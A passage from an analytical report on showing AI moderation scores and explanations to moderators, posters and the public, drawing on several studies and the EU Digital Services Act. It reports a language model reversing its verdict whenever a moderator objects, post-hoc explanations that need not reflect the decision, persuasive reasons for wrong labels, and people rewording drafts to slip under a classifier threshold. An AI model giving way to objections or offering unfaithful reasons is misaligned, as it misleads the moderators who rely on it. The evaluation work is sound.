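In the experiment, people marked the targets and offensive expressions in advance, and the researchers chose three suitable paraphrases for each comment from ten that GPT-4o wrote. A live version that left all of this to a model without checks might turn a hateful comment into an acceptable one. Appeals would also be awkward, because commenters would be defending words that the moderator might never have read. A site could reduce both risks by requiring moderators to open the original before they ban anyone or decide an appeal.

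## Explaining scores and their limits to moderators

A moderator looking at a flagged comment may want to know why it got its score, how often the model is right, or which setting turned the score into an alert. People use the word "transparency" for all three kinds of information. The table gives all three for comment 7 in the invented dispute between Ana and Ben, where Ben accuses Ana of wasting everyone's time and the risk score reaches 0.66.

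| Question | What the tool could show | What the moderator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Why this score? | "Ben has explained his edit twice and now accuses Ana of wasting time" | Check it against the discussion |
| How good is the model? | "An attack followed 11 of the last 100 alerts on this site" | Decide how seriously to take the alert |
| Why an alert? | "Alert threshold 0.60, set by the moderation team in March" | Ask the team to change the threshold |

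The first answer is accurate and sounds convincing, but the second shows that 89% of the model's alerts are false alarms. The third explains why a score of 0.66 raised an alert when 0.59 would not have, but it gives no information about the dispute. A score history helps only with the first question, and only partly, because it shows where the score rose but not why.

### Highlighted words and named rules

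The simplest explanation highlights the words that influenced the score. Lai, Carton and colleagues built this into a toxicity classifier in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). One neural network selects words from a comment, and a second uses only those words to decide whether the comment is toxic. The first network learns to select as few words as it can without making the decisions much worse. The highlighted words are therefore the only ones used in the decision, which is not true of every highlighting method.

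Highlights can help moderators spot a mistake. The model wrongly flagged a Wikipedia comment whose author swore while laughing at something funny and then thanked the person who wrote it. A moderator who saw that only the swear word was highlighted could dismiss the alert quickly. But highlights are little help with Ana's polite comment 6, which is a problem only because of what Ben had already written.

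Highlighted words are a local explanation, meaning they explain one prediction. Lai and colleagues also showed people a global explanation, a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, but not how often it is right.

A tool can also name the rule a comment breaks. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A generic explanation repeats the relevant part of the policy, such as a paragraph banning dehumanising comparisons. A structured explanation connects the policy to the words of the post. For "immigrants are parasites", it would mark "immigrants" as the target and a protected group, and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison. A moderator can then disagree with one of the marks, for example because the post is quoting somebody else's insult.

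### Votes from several classifiers

*Crossmod* (2019) describes a Reddit tool that combines many classifiers, each trained on moderators' past decisions in a different community. Such a tool could show moderators how many of the classifiers would remove a comment. "70 of 100 communities would probably remove this" is easier to understand than a score of 0.70. However, the classifiers may share mistakes, so 70 votes are much weaker evidence than 70 independent opinions. Moderators also can't tell from the votes why a comment should be removed.

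The tool's developers interviewed 11 moderators from 10 communities before building it. They then ran it on simulated live conversations from two communities with more than 10 million subscribers each, and four moderators reviewed comments it had scored. It was 86% accurate at identifying comments the moderators would remove, with recall above 87.5%. They would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, though 98.3% of these were still online.

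These figures probably overstate how precise the tool would be in use. If they all describe the same set of comments, the moderators must have considered at least 83% of them removable, far more than in an ordinary discussion. With a recall of 87.5%, the implied false positive rate is about 21%. If only 10% of comments were removable, the same error rates would give a precision of about 31%. The moderators may also have been stricter in the study than they would be in their own communities, where they would have to deal with complaints about removals.

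*MoMoE* (2025) describes a similar system made of small language models, each of which specialises in one community or one type of violation. The system chooses and weights the models, combines their predictions, and has a language model write an explanation. The method of combining predictions can determine whether a comment is flagged. Suppose three community models give a comment scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.61, so a tool with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the comment. A majority vote would not, because only one of the three scores is above 0.5. A moderator who saw the votes and weights would know that the flag resulted from one community's standards.

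The written explanation might not reveal this. The language model writes the explanation after the decision, so it can give a plausible reason that did not affect the votes.

### Written reasons from a language model

A language model can also judge a post and justify its verdict in the same answer. *LLM-Mod* (2024) tested this by giving GPT-3.5, now a very outdated model, the rules of several Reddit communities and asking whether posts broke them. The model correctly passed 92.3% of 600 acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of 144 posts that broke a rule. The researchers made the second group difficult on purpose by choosing or writing violations that a keyword filter would miss.

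People who post on ChangeMyView must argue for a view they hold. One post's title called running the best exercise, but the text attributed this opinion to a friend and said the author had seen better results from weightlifting. The model approved the post because it "adequately explains the reasoning behind the user's view". Newer models make fewer mistakes like this, but moderators still cannot tell from a well-written justification whether the verdict is correct.

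The model also reversed its verdicts easily. It flagged a joke based on two meanings of "straight" as offensive, then withdrew the verdict when a researcher, playing a moderator, replied that the joke did not discriminate. The researcher was probably right, but a model that reverses its verdict whenever a moderator objects cannot act as a check on the moderator. In another test, the researchers told the model that a post broke a certain rule, and it consistently found the offending part and explained the problem. This is useful for writing removal notices, but it also suggests that a model might produce good reasons for someone else's verdict, whether or not that verdict is right.

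### Structured explanations and speed

Calabrese and colleagues tested explanations with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, 800 with no explanation, 800 with a generic explanation and 800 with a structured one. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and rotated the sets of posts between them.

Structured explanations cut moderators' average time per post by 7.4%, from 18.14 to 16.80 seconds, while generic ones had no measurable effect. With structured explanations, a moderator working continuously for eight hours would review about 1,714 posts instead of 1,588. Nine moderators became significantly faster with them and three became slower, though all three had received the structured explanations first, when they were still getting used to the posts.

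In a survey afterwards, 84% of respondents preferred structured explanations. Only 8% had consistently used the generic ones, while 80% had looked at them only when in doubt. Moderators who know the policy well presumably gain little from reading it again.

The researchers found no significant change in accuracy. Overall accuracy is a weak test here, because 90% of the posts in each condition broke the policy, so anyone who always answered "violation" would have scored 90%. The other 10% are more informative, because their explanations wrongly pointed to a violation. The moderators did not do significantly worse on these posts with explanations than without. Another 10% of posts did break the policy but had explanations that gave the wrong reason, so a moderator who trusted them would still have reached the right verdict.

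A live tool might save less time, because the structured explanations came from a human-annotated dataset and the researchers improved some of them by hand. The researchers did not use the best available model for generating such explanations because its F1 score was only 53%. The explanations they used were mostly correct, but some moderators still noticed and criticised the errors.

### Explanations for choosing when to trust a model

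Lai and colleagues used explanations to help people write rules for when to trust a model, instead of helping them judge one comment at a time. In this approach, which they call conditional delegation, a rule might flag a comment only if it contains "idiot" and the model also classifies it as toxic. This should avoid flagging a comment like "I felt like an idiot", which an ordinary keyword rule might flag.

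The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers and excluded six who did badly on practice questions. Each person wrote at least ten rules for either Wikipedia comments, which the researchers had used to train the model, or Reddit comments, which they had not. One group wrote ordinary keyword rules. The other three groups wrote delegation rules. One of these saw only the model's verdicts, another saw the verdicts with highlighted words, and the third saw both plus the global list of 15 words.

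Delegation rules gave higher precision than the model alone on both sites. On Wikipedia they also beat ordinary keyword rules. Even "you" was a useful delegation rule there, because the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. On Reddit, where the model was much worse, delegation rules did not beat keyword rules.

Neither kind of explanation improved precision. The global list helped people write rules faster, but on Reddit their combined rules were less precise than both ordinary keyword rules and the rules of people who saw only the model's verdicts. Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose common words with low precision, such as one swear word that is often harmless on Reddit. But the same share of people, 58.6%, chose that word with the list as with verdicts alone, so that word cannot explain the difference by itself. The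 list showed what influenced the model's verdicts, and some participants probably took this as a guide to where the model was reliable.

### Pointing out what an existing label missed

Most explanations give reasons for a score. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model, ComplLLM, that instead looks for evidence an existing recommendation has missed. Guo and colleagues define the value of a signal, such as "promotes violence", by how much it could improve decisions:

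value = best possible accuracy with the recommendation and the signal − best possible accuracy with the recommendation alone

Suppose reviewers have labelled 100 conversations "not toxic", but 20 of them are toxic. Accepting every label gives 80 correct decisions. The signal "promotes violence" appears in 15 of the conversations, 12 of which are toxic. Reversing the label for those 15 gives 89 correct decisions, so using the signal raises accuracy by nine percentage points. Another signal, "contains an insult", appears in 30 conversations, 12 of which are toxic. These conversations are more likely to be toxic than the rest, but most are not toxic, so the best decision is still to keep the label, and the signal has no value by this measure.

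The researchers tested ComplLLM in an experiment with a preregistered analysis plan. They recruited 232 people online and paid a bonus for each correct answer. Each participant read 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's last reply was toxic. The correct answer was the majority verdict of a large group of annotators. Participants always saw the verdict of one demographic group among those annotators, and they received a different kind of extra help for each set of seven conversations.

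| Extra help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| A model's verdict, "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| Patterns linked to toxicity, found by a method called HypotheSAEs | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| Patterns the existing verdict had missed, found by ComplLLM | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

Only ComplLLM's signals helped. This is good evidence that the content of an explanation matters, but choosing signals for what they add to the existing verdict may not fully explain the benefit. ComplLLM also showed a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation, while HypotheSAEs showed only features such as the presence of explicit insults. ComplLLM also learned to give no signal when it could not improve on the verdict, so the presence of a signal could itself suggest that the verdict was wrong.

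The benefit also varied between participants, with an average gain of 0.45 in log odds and a standard deviation of 0.46. If the gains follow a normal distribution, about one participant in six gained nothing or did worse.

Accuracy was puzzlingly low in all four conditions. In the dataset, the demographic group's verdict matched the majority's 84.7% of the time, so if the conversations in the experiment were typical, participants could have scored about 85% by copying the verdict on their screens. They apparently relied on it too little. The participants were not moderators and the conversations were not disputes between people, so a moderation team might use the same signals differently.

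### Persuasive reasons for the wrong answer

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) examines the opposite problem, relying too much on an explanation. The researchers used GPT-3 to generate arguments that each of 100 tweets was hateful and also that it was not. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States, and three people rated each combination of tweet and explanation from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

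The next table rearranges the published averages to show what would happen if the explanations all argued for the correct label or all argued for the wrong one. A larger gap means people were better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones.

| Explanation | Hateful tweets | Harmless tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96 | 3.16 | 0.80 |
| Short, for the correct label | 3.94 | 2.73 | 1.21 |
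| Short, for the wrong label | 3.57 | 3.64 | −0.07 |
| Short, for both labels | 3.97 | 3.14 | 0.83 |
| Step by step, for the correct label | 4.39 | 2.69 | 1.70 |
| Step by step, for the wrong label | 3.81 | 3.25 | 0.56 |
| Step by step, for both labels | 4.11 | 3.13 | 0.98 |

When short explanations supported the wrong label, people rated the harmless tweets as slightly more hateful than the hateful ones. If a model made mistakes equally often on both kinds of tweet, its short explanations would have to support the correct label about 68% of the time for people's ratings to separate hateful from harmless tweets as well as they did without explanations. Step-by-step arguments for the wrong label misled people less, perhaps because elaborate reasons for a false conclusion are easier to see through.

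Showing both sides removed most of the harm, but with short explanations, people did no better than they did with none. They did somewhat better with the step-by-step pairs, but these averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end. Few moderators with a long queue would read that much about a single tweet.

Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. This figure is less convincing than the averages because two panels of three people can disagree by chance. It counts the tweets on which the majority verdict of three people who saw an explanation differed from that of three others who saw none. If each person had a 70% chance of calling a particular tweet hateful, two panels would reach different verdicts 34% of the time. The dataset's own annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets, so many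 of the verdicts were probably this unstable.

The Snapchat moderators were not misled in the same way. They had training and experience, and the marks on the posts contained no arguments, unlike GPT-3's explanations. The two studies do not show which of these differences mattered more.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias can lead a moderator to remove a harmless comment because the tool flagged it, or to overlook a harmful one because the tool did not. Anchoring is a related bias in which people's estimates shift towards the first number they see. A moderator who would otherwise put the chance of an attack at 10% might say 30% after seeing a score of 0.54.

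An explanation can make both biases worse if it only makes the advice more persuasive. Suppose a moderator has two options and the tool recommends one of them. Let a be the share of recommendations that are right, r the share of right recommendations the moderator follows, and w the share of wrong ones the moderator follows. Then:

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If an explanation raises both r and w by an amount d, accuracy changes by d × (2a − 1). If d is 10 percentage points and the tool is right 80% of the time, the moderator's accuracy would rise by 6 points. If only 11% of alerts are right, as in the earlier calculation for a site where 5% of conversations derail, accuracy on those alerts would fall by 7.8 points. A good explanation must therefore raise r more than w. Testing this requires a trial that includes wrong recommendations and reports the results for them separately.

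The experiment with ComplLLM suggests that too little reliance is also harmful. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

A tool could ask for the moderator's judgement before showing the score, as Schluger and colleagues did in their interviews, so that the score cannot anchor the first answer. Like hiding user histories at first, this takes time. If recording a first answer took three seconds, that would be more than twice the time structured explanations saved at Snapchat. A site could limit the procedure to bans and other serious decisions. The procedure fails if moderators know that everything in the queue has a high score. Mixing in some randomly chosen low-scoring items would make the first judgement more independent.

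Another remedy is to show the site's own error rate next to each alert. A moderator who knows that 11 of 100 alerts are right has a good reason to read the discussion before acting. But the moderator still can't tell which 11 are right, and some moderators may start to ignore alerts altogether.

A tool could also show its uncertainty as a range. For the Wikipedia dispute that five language models assessed in the earlier example, "20–70%" would convey the uncertainty better than any single estimate. But if most ranges were that wide, moderators would learn little from them. It might be simpler for the tool to give no recommendation when its models' estimates conflict, and to display a note that a person needs to read the discussion.

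Calabrese, Guo, Lai, Wang and their colleagues did not test any of these remedies, so the arguments for using them in moderation rest more on reasoning than on measurement. A site could test them by giving moderators the same past cases with the score shown first, with the score shown after their own judgement, or with a local error rate beside the score. The test would need to include many cases that the model got wrong.

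### Trying a model on past cases

Moderators can also learn a tool's limits by running it on their own community's past cases before they adopt it. Lai and colleagues used a version of their model to report toxic comments in a Reddit community, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because of false alarms. A trial on old comments might have revealed the problem without adding to anyone's work.

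Reddit's Rules Hub lets moderators test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and its logs show them why the system acted, according to *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026). These features matter because the system assesses whether a post violates the "intent" of a rule, so moderators cannot predict its decisions by reading a list of keywords. Reddit does not consider the system ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities.

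Wikimedia's Automoderator automatically reverts edits with a high risk score. Volunteers judged a sample of past edits and compared their verdicts with what the tool would have done at different thresholds. ModSandbox, a research tool from 2023, lets moderators test automated rules on existing posts and highlights likely false alarms and missed violations.

A small trial can miss a rule's errors. A rule that wrongly catches 5% of harmless posts has almost a 5% chance of catching none in a sample of 60 harmless posts. On a site with 10,000 harmless posts a day, that rule would wrongly catch about 500 a day. The sample should also contain violations at the same rate as the site. If moderators adjust a rule until it works on the sample, they need a second set of posts to test whether it works on others.

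The past decisions may be inconsistent. Koshy and colleagues cite audits in which moderators disagreed in as many as 16% and 23% of cases, so a tool that differs from the log in 15% of cases might be no less consistent than another moderator. Bots may also have made some of the logged decisions. *The Gray Area* separates disagreements that involve a bot from those between people. A trial should do the same, or the new tool could get credit for repeating an old bot's mistakes. Where the tool and the log disagree, two moderators could judge the post again without seeing either decision.

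## Showing scores to participants and the public

People other than moderators might also want to see a risk score. The Cornell prototype keeps its forecasts behind a password. A site could instead show them to participants, who can still change what they are about to post, or to everyone, as Wikimedia does with its scores for edits.

A password gives limited protection. Schluger and colleagues used a version of CRAFT that anyone can download, so a determined troll could score conversations without the prototype. But the password keeps a convenient live list of at-risk discussions away from people who want to disrupt them.

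### ConvoWizard, a warning for people writing a reply

Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, gave CRAFT's forecasts to the people taking part in a discussion. Their tool, ConvoWizard, is a Chrome browser extension for ChangeMyView that works only on Reddit's old desktop site. It works as follows:

1. When someone clicks "reply", the extension sends the existing comments to a server, which returns their risk score.
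2. If the score is above 0.55, a box warns that the conversation is tense and might become uncivil. A higher score gives a deeper red.
3. While the person writes, the extension sends the draft every five seconds and gets back the score the conversation would have if the person posted it.
4. Another box turns red if the draft would raise the risk. If the conversation is already tense and the draft would lower the risk, the box turns green.

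The feedback on the draft depends on this difference, where very small changes count as zero:

change = CRAFT(c₁, …, cₙ, draft) − CRAFT(c₁, …, cₙ)

The Cornell prototype's arrow uses the same subtraction, but a moderator sees it only after the comment is public. ConvoWizard's messages refer only to "tension", with no blame and no advice about whether to post.

ChangeMyView's moderators agreed to the study and pinned an announcement about it. The researchers gave each participant a personal login and turned away anyone without an established history in the community, to keep out trolls who might sign up to practise writing comments that set off the warning.

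In the first phase, 47 people used the full tool for 30 days and then answered a survey. Fourteen of those who volunteered to continue completed a second phase, a 60-day randomised experiment. When a participant first clicked "reply" under a post, the extension decided at random whether to show its feedback for that post. It recorded the drafts either way, so the researchers could compare how the same person wrote with and without feedback.

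### How the warnings changed drafts

Chang and colleagues paired each reply written without feedback with a reply that the same person wrote with feedback, at a similar level of risk. This gave 334 pairs. The table shows the results for conversations that were already tense.

| Measure | Feedback hidden | Feedback shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 174.2 seconds | 189.5 seconds |
| Correlation between time spent writing and the draft's risk score | +0.05 | −0.06 |
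| Comments classed as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Sentences that were questions | 15.3% | 20.4% |

Drafts tended to become slightly riskier as people wrote without feedback, but slightly less risky when they had it. With feedback, people also spent 9% longer on a reply, although their comments were not significantly longer.

These effects are small, and parts of the pattern are hard to explain. Drafting time also rose by 7% in calm conversations, from 124.3 to 133.4 seconds. That increase was not statistically significant, but it is close enough to the 9% rise in tense conversations to make it doubtful that only people in tense conversations slowed down. Drafts in calm conversations also tended to become less risky over time, but this tendency was weaker with feedback (a correlation of −0.06) than without it (−0.13). The statistical tests treat replies as independent observations, although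 many came from the same few people.

The risk scores are also a circular measure of success, because CRAFT produced both the feedback and the scores for the drafts. A falling score shows that people wrote replies that CRAFT rates as less risky, but not that the other person found them less provoking. The changes in drafting time and questions avoid this problem but are only indirect signs of a calmer reply. Chang and colleagues did not measure whether fewer conversations derailed.

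### What participants thought of it

Participants gave several reasons to warn people directly instead of waiting for a moderator. Thirty-two of the 47 had posted something on ChangeMyView that they later regretted as uncivil. Twenty-five said moderators usually dealt with uncivil comments within a few hours, and 15 said it took longer. Twenty-two said that an uncivil comment left in place usually led to more of them. Of those 22, only four thought that removing the comment later usually helped the discussion recover, and ten said the discussion was normally over by then.

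Thirty-five of the 47 participants remembered seeing the feedback on their drafts change. Of these, 27 found it at least somewhat useful, and 19 said it had stopped them from posting something they might have regretted. Among all 47, 9 rated the tool better than themselves at judging whether a draft would raise tension, 23 rated it about the same, and 15 rated it worse.

The table shows how many participants had each problem with the feedback on their drafts.

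| Problem | Sometimes | Often or very often |
|---|---|---|
| It warned about a harmless draft | 20 | 9 |
| It missed a draft that would clearly raise tension | 13 | 3 |
| A trivial edit changed its verdict | 15 | 14 |

Chang and colleagues report that 62% of participants found false positives a common issue, but that figure includes 20 people who had the problem only "sometimes". Just as many participants had trouble with unstable verdicts, and more of them had it often. One participant stopped paying attention to the feedback because it "flipflopped regularly". Nearly half wanted explanations of the warnings, and one complained of having to rethink a whole statement without learning why the new version was better.

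Even so, 64% of participants thought that wide use of ConvoWizard would improve discussion on ChangeMyView, 34% expected little or no effect, and one person expected harm. The participants had volunteered for a study about civility, so they were probably more open to such a tool than most of the community. The people who most need a warning may be the least likely to heed it. One participant almost always knew when a conversation was turning uncivil and usually posted anyway.

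### Gaming the score and avoiding disagreement

A tool that rescores a draft every few seconds also lets people learn how to get past it. Suppose the threshold is 0.55 and different wordings of a hostile comment score 0.62 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, each wording has about an 8% chance of scoring below the threshold. Someone who tries ten has about a 57% chance of finding at least one that does, and checking them takes less than a minute. If the moderators' queue uses the same model, the comment will also rank low there.

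Well-meaning people can also learn to adjust their wording just to get a lower risk score. One participant avoided words such as "you" whether or not the comment was confrontational. Another tested the tool and found that direct insults did not always trigger it. A site could slow down this kind of gaming by checking each draft only once, but this would also make it harder for people to learn from the feedback.

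Showing scores may also lead people to give up legitimate arguments. One participant kept rewording replies until the warning colour disappeared, but found the results "too wishy-washy to change anyone's view", which defeats the purpose of ChangeMyView. Another found that the tool always marked discussions about a particular slur red because they contained the word. Chang and colleagues warn that such tools could discourage disagreement or police people's tone in ways that silence some social groups more than others.

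Some people who see a warning may not reply at all. Of the 38 participants who remembered the warning about the existing conversation changing, 20 said it had affected whether they posted. The survey did not ask whether it made them more or less likely to post, but 29 of the 47 respondents said they were generally less willing to join a discussion that seemed likely to turn uncivil. CRAFT flagged more than half of the civil ChangeMyView conversations in the later benchmark, so many of these warnings could keep people out of discussions that would have stayed civil. The researchers recorded both cancelled and posted replies, but do not report whether people cancelled more often when they saw the feedback.

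A false warning does less damage when shown to a participant than to a moderator, because the participant knows what they meant and can ignore it. Chang and colleagues also suggest that a community's moderators could decide whether to allow the tool, and could limit it to people with a minimum level of activity.

### Open scores on Wikipedia

ORES was more open than either Cornell tool. Anyone could request an edit's score through a public web interface, and Wikimedia published the models' source code, training data and performance statistics. Aaron Halfaker, who co-developed ORES, and his colleague Dario Taraborelli argued that flagging edits as good or bad "with little room for scrutiny or correction" changes how people see the edits and their authors. The Register (2015) reported that the two planned to look for bias in the models and were collecting feedback.

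Public scores have helped people find faults. TeBlunthuis and colleagues relied on them to measure the effect of Wikipedia's flags. An editor who disagrees with a score can also show others the edit and its score, which nobody outside a company can do when only its moderators see the scores.

Other people build tools on these public scores, so Wikimedia had to warn the tools' maintainers and offer them help before moving to Lift Wing. Outside companies can also get the newer scores in bulk. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a data service that supplies a Revert Risk score with article revisions in most of Wikipedia's languages.

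Making scores public makes it difficult to prevent people from profiling editors. Wikipedia shows who made each edit, so anyone can calculate an editor's average score, even if the moderation tools never display one. A public list of the "riskiest" editors based on ORES scores would repeat the model's bias against unregistered editors.

Publishing forecasts would be riskier than publishing scores for edits. An edit score describes something a person has already done, but a forecast can cast suspicion on people who have said nothing wrong, including the likely target of an attack. Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, because a public ranking of the discussions most likely to turn into fights would attract spectators and people who want to start one. A site could reduce these risks by publishing forecasts only after a discussion has ended, without usernames and along with the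 actual outcomes. Researchers could then check the error rates, although the usernames would be easy to recover if the discussion itself is public.

### What EU law requires platforms to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), listed as in force on EUR-Lex (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022), requires online services to disclose how they use automation in moderation, but not to show anyone a risk score. The table summarises the main duties in the final text from the Council of the European Union.

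| Who receives the information | What the provider must disclose | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in the terms and conditions | Its moderation tools and procedures, including algorithmic decision-making and human review | 14 |
| Everyone, in a report at least once a year | How and why it uses automated means, indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and any safeguards | 15 |
| A person who reports illegal content | Whether it used automated means to process the report or decide on it | 16 |
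| A person whose content or account it restricts | The reasons, any use of automated means in the decision, and whether such means detected the content | 17 |
| Everyone, through a public database | Its statements of reasons, without personal data | 24 |

Suppose a platform's model flags Ben's insult to Ana and a moderator removes it. The platform must tell Ben which rule he broke, what facts it relied on and that an automated system detected the comment. It does not have to tell him the comment's score, 0.92, or the threshold, 0.80. This seems reasonable, because the score is not why the comment broke the rule, and knowing the exact threshold would help people stay below it.

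Ben has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Article 20 requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not only by automated means. Articles 16 and 17 do not set this condition for the first decision. Article 20 does not forbid the reviewer from seeing the score that led to the removal, so automation bias could affect both decisions unless the platform hides the score at first.

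Micro and small enterprises do not have to publish the annual reports, run a complaint system or submit statements to the database unless they operate a very large platform. Very large platforms must report at least every six months and break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. The breakdown can show that a model works well in German but badly in Maltese, which an overall average would hide.

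However, Article 15 does not specify which error rate to report. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, the tool caught 8 of the 10 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 99 others. It classified 899 comments correctly, so its provider could report an accuracy of about 90%, even though 93% of its flags were wrong. A tool that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99%. Reports would be more informative if they gave precision, recall and the base rate together.

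According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act now in effect*, inconsistent reports had made it hard to compare providers. Common templates have applied since July 1, 2025, and the Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* required the first reports using them by the beginning of 2026. Even a well-designed report covers a whole service, so moderators would still need local figures to judge the alerts in their own community.

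### AI help for people who report illegal content

Platforms could also show an AI's judgement to people who report content. Under the DSA, reports should include "a sufficiently substantiated explanation" of why the content is illegal, which is hard to write without legal training. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help.

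They gave 450 people a simulated social media feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German criminal law. The illegal posts were two versions of one case, such as hate speech, incitement, banned symbols or drug sales. Participants had to choose the relevant legal provision and explain their report. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- One group had no AI help.
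- Another saw a single provision suggested by the AI, already highlighted, with a short rationale.
- The last group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

People with AI help received correct assistance for one illegal post and deliberately wrong assistance for the other. Some errors were close to correct, such as suggesting the provision on incitement for a case of hate speech. In other cases, the AI suggested a related but overly broad provision or one unrelated to the post.

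When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. Their mistakes were also legally closer to the right answer. The advantage was clearest when the AI's suggestion was a near miss or too broad, since these errors are harder to spot than irrelevant suggestions. A single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct, but people's own explanations were no better than with no help, and sometimes worse.

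This is consistent with what Wang and colleagues found when they showed people arguments for both labels. But the AI was wrong about half of the illegal posts in the 2026 study. If a live assistant were wrong about one in ten, the gain in accuracy from showing both sides would be about a fifth as large, and people would still spend the extra time on the nine it got right.

Better reports would also help moderators, because a report under the wrong provision can reach the wrong team or lead to an unnecessary removal. People who report content also face a risk, because Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. A single report under the wrong provision is unlikely to qualify, but someone who regularly accepted an assistant's overly broad suggestions could come under suspicion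 for its mistakes.

### What a forecast can justify

Wikipedia forbids formal sanctions before an offence, so even a very high forecast can justify only informal steps there. The harm from a false alarm depends on the step. If an administrator only watches a discussion, its participants lose nothing. A reminder to everyone to stay civil is a small annoyance, while a private message to one editor implies that this person is the problem.

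Other sites may allow stronger steps, such as locking a thread. If 11 of 100 alerts are right, as in the earlier calculation, a moderator who locked every flagged thread would lock 89 civil ones to stop 11 attacks. Even in those 11, the lock would silence the person about to be attacked as well as the attacker.

The DSA's rules on suspending people for misuse also depend on what a person has already posted, not on predictions about their next comment. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning. Platforms must consider how many such items the person posted, what share of the person's posts these make up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended.

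Article 18 requires a hosting provider to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety "is likely to take place". A specific threat in a comment could meet that standard, but a score of 0.54 for a dispute about an encyclopedia article could not.

The duty to give reasons may also not cover locks based on forecasts. Article 17 applies to restrictions a provider imposes because somebody's content is illegal or breaks its terms. A platform that locks a civil discussion purely because of a forecast accuses nobody of either. On a literal reading, it might owe the participants no explanation, although it would have to explain itself to someone whose insult it removed. A site that acts on forecasts could still tell everyone in the discussion that a prediction prompted the lock, how often such predictions are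 correct on that site, and how to ask a person to lift it.
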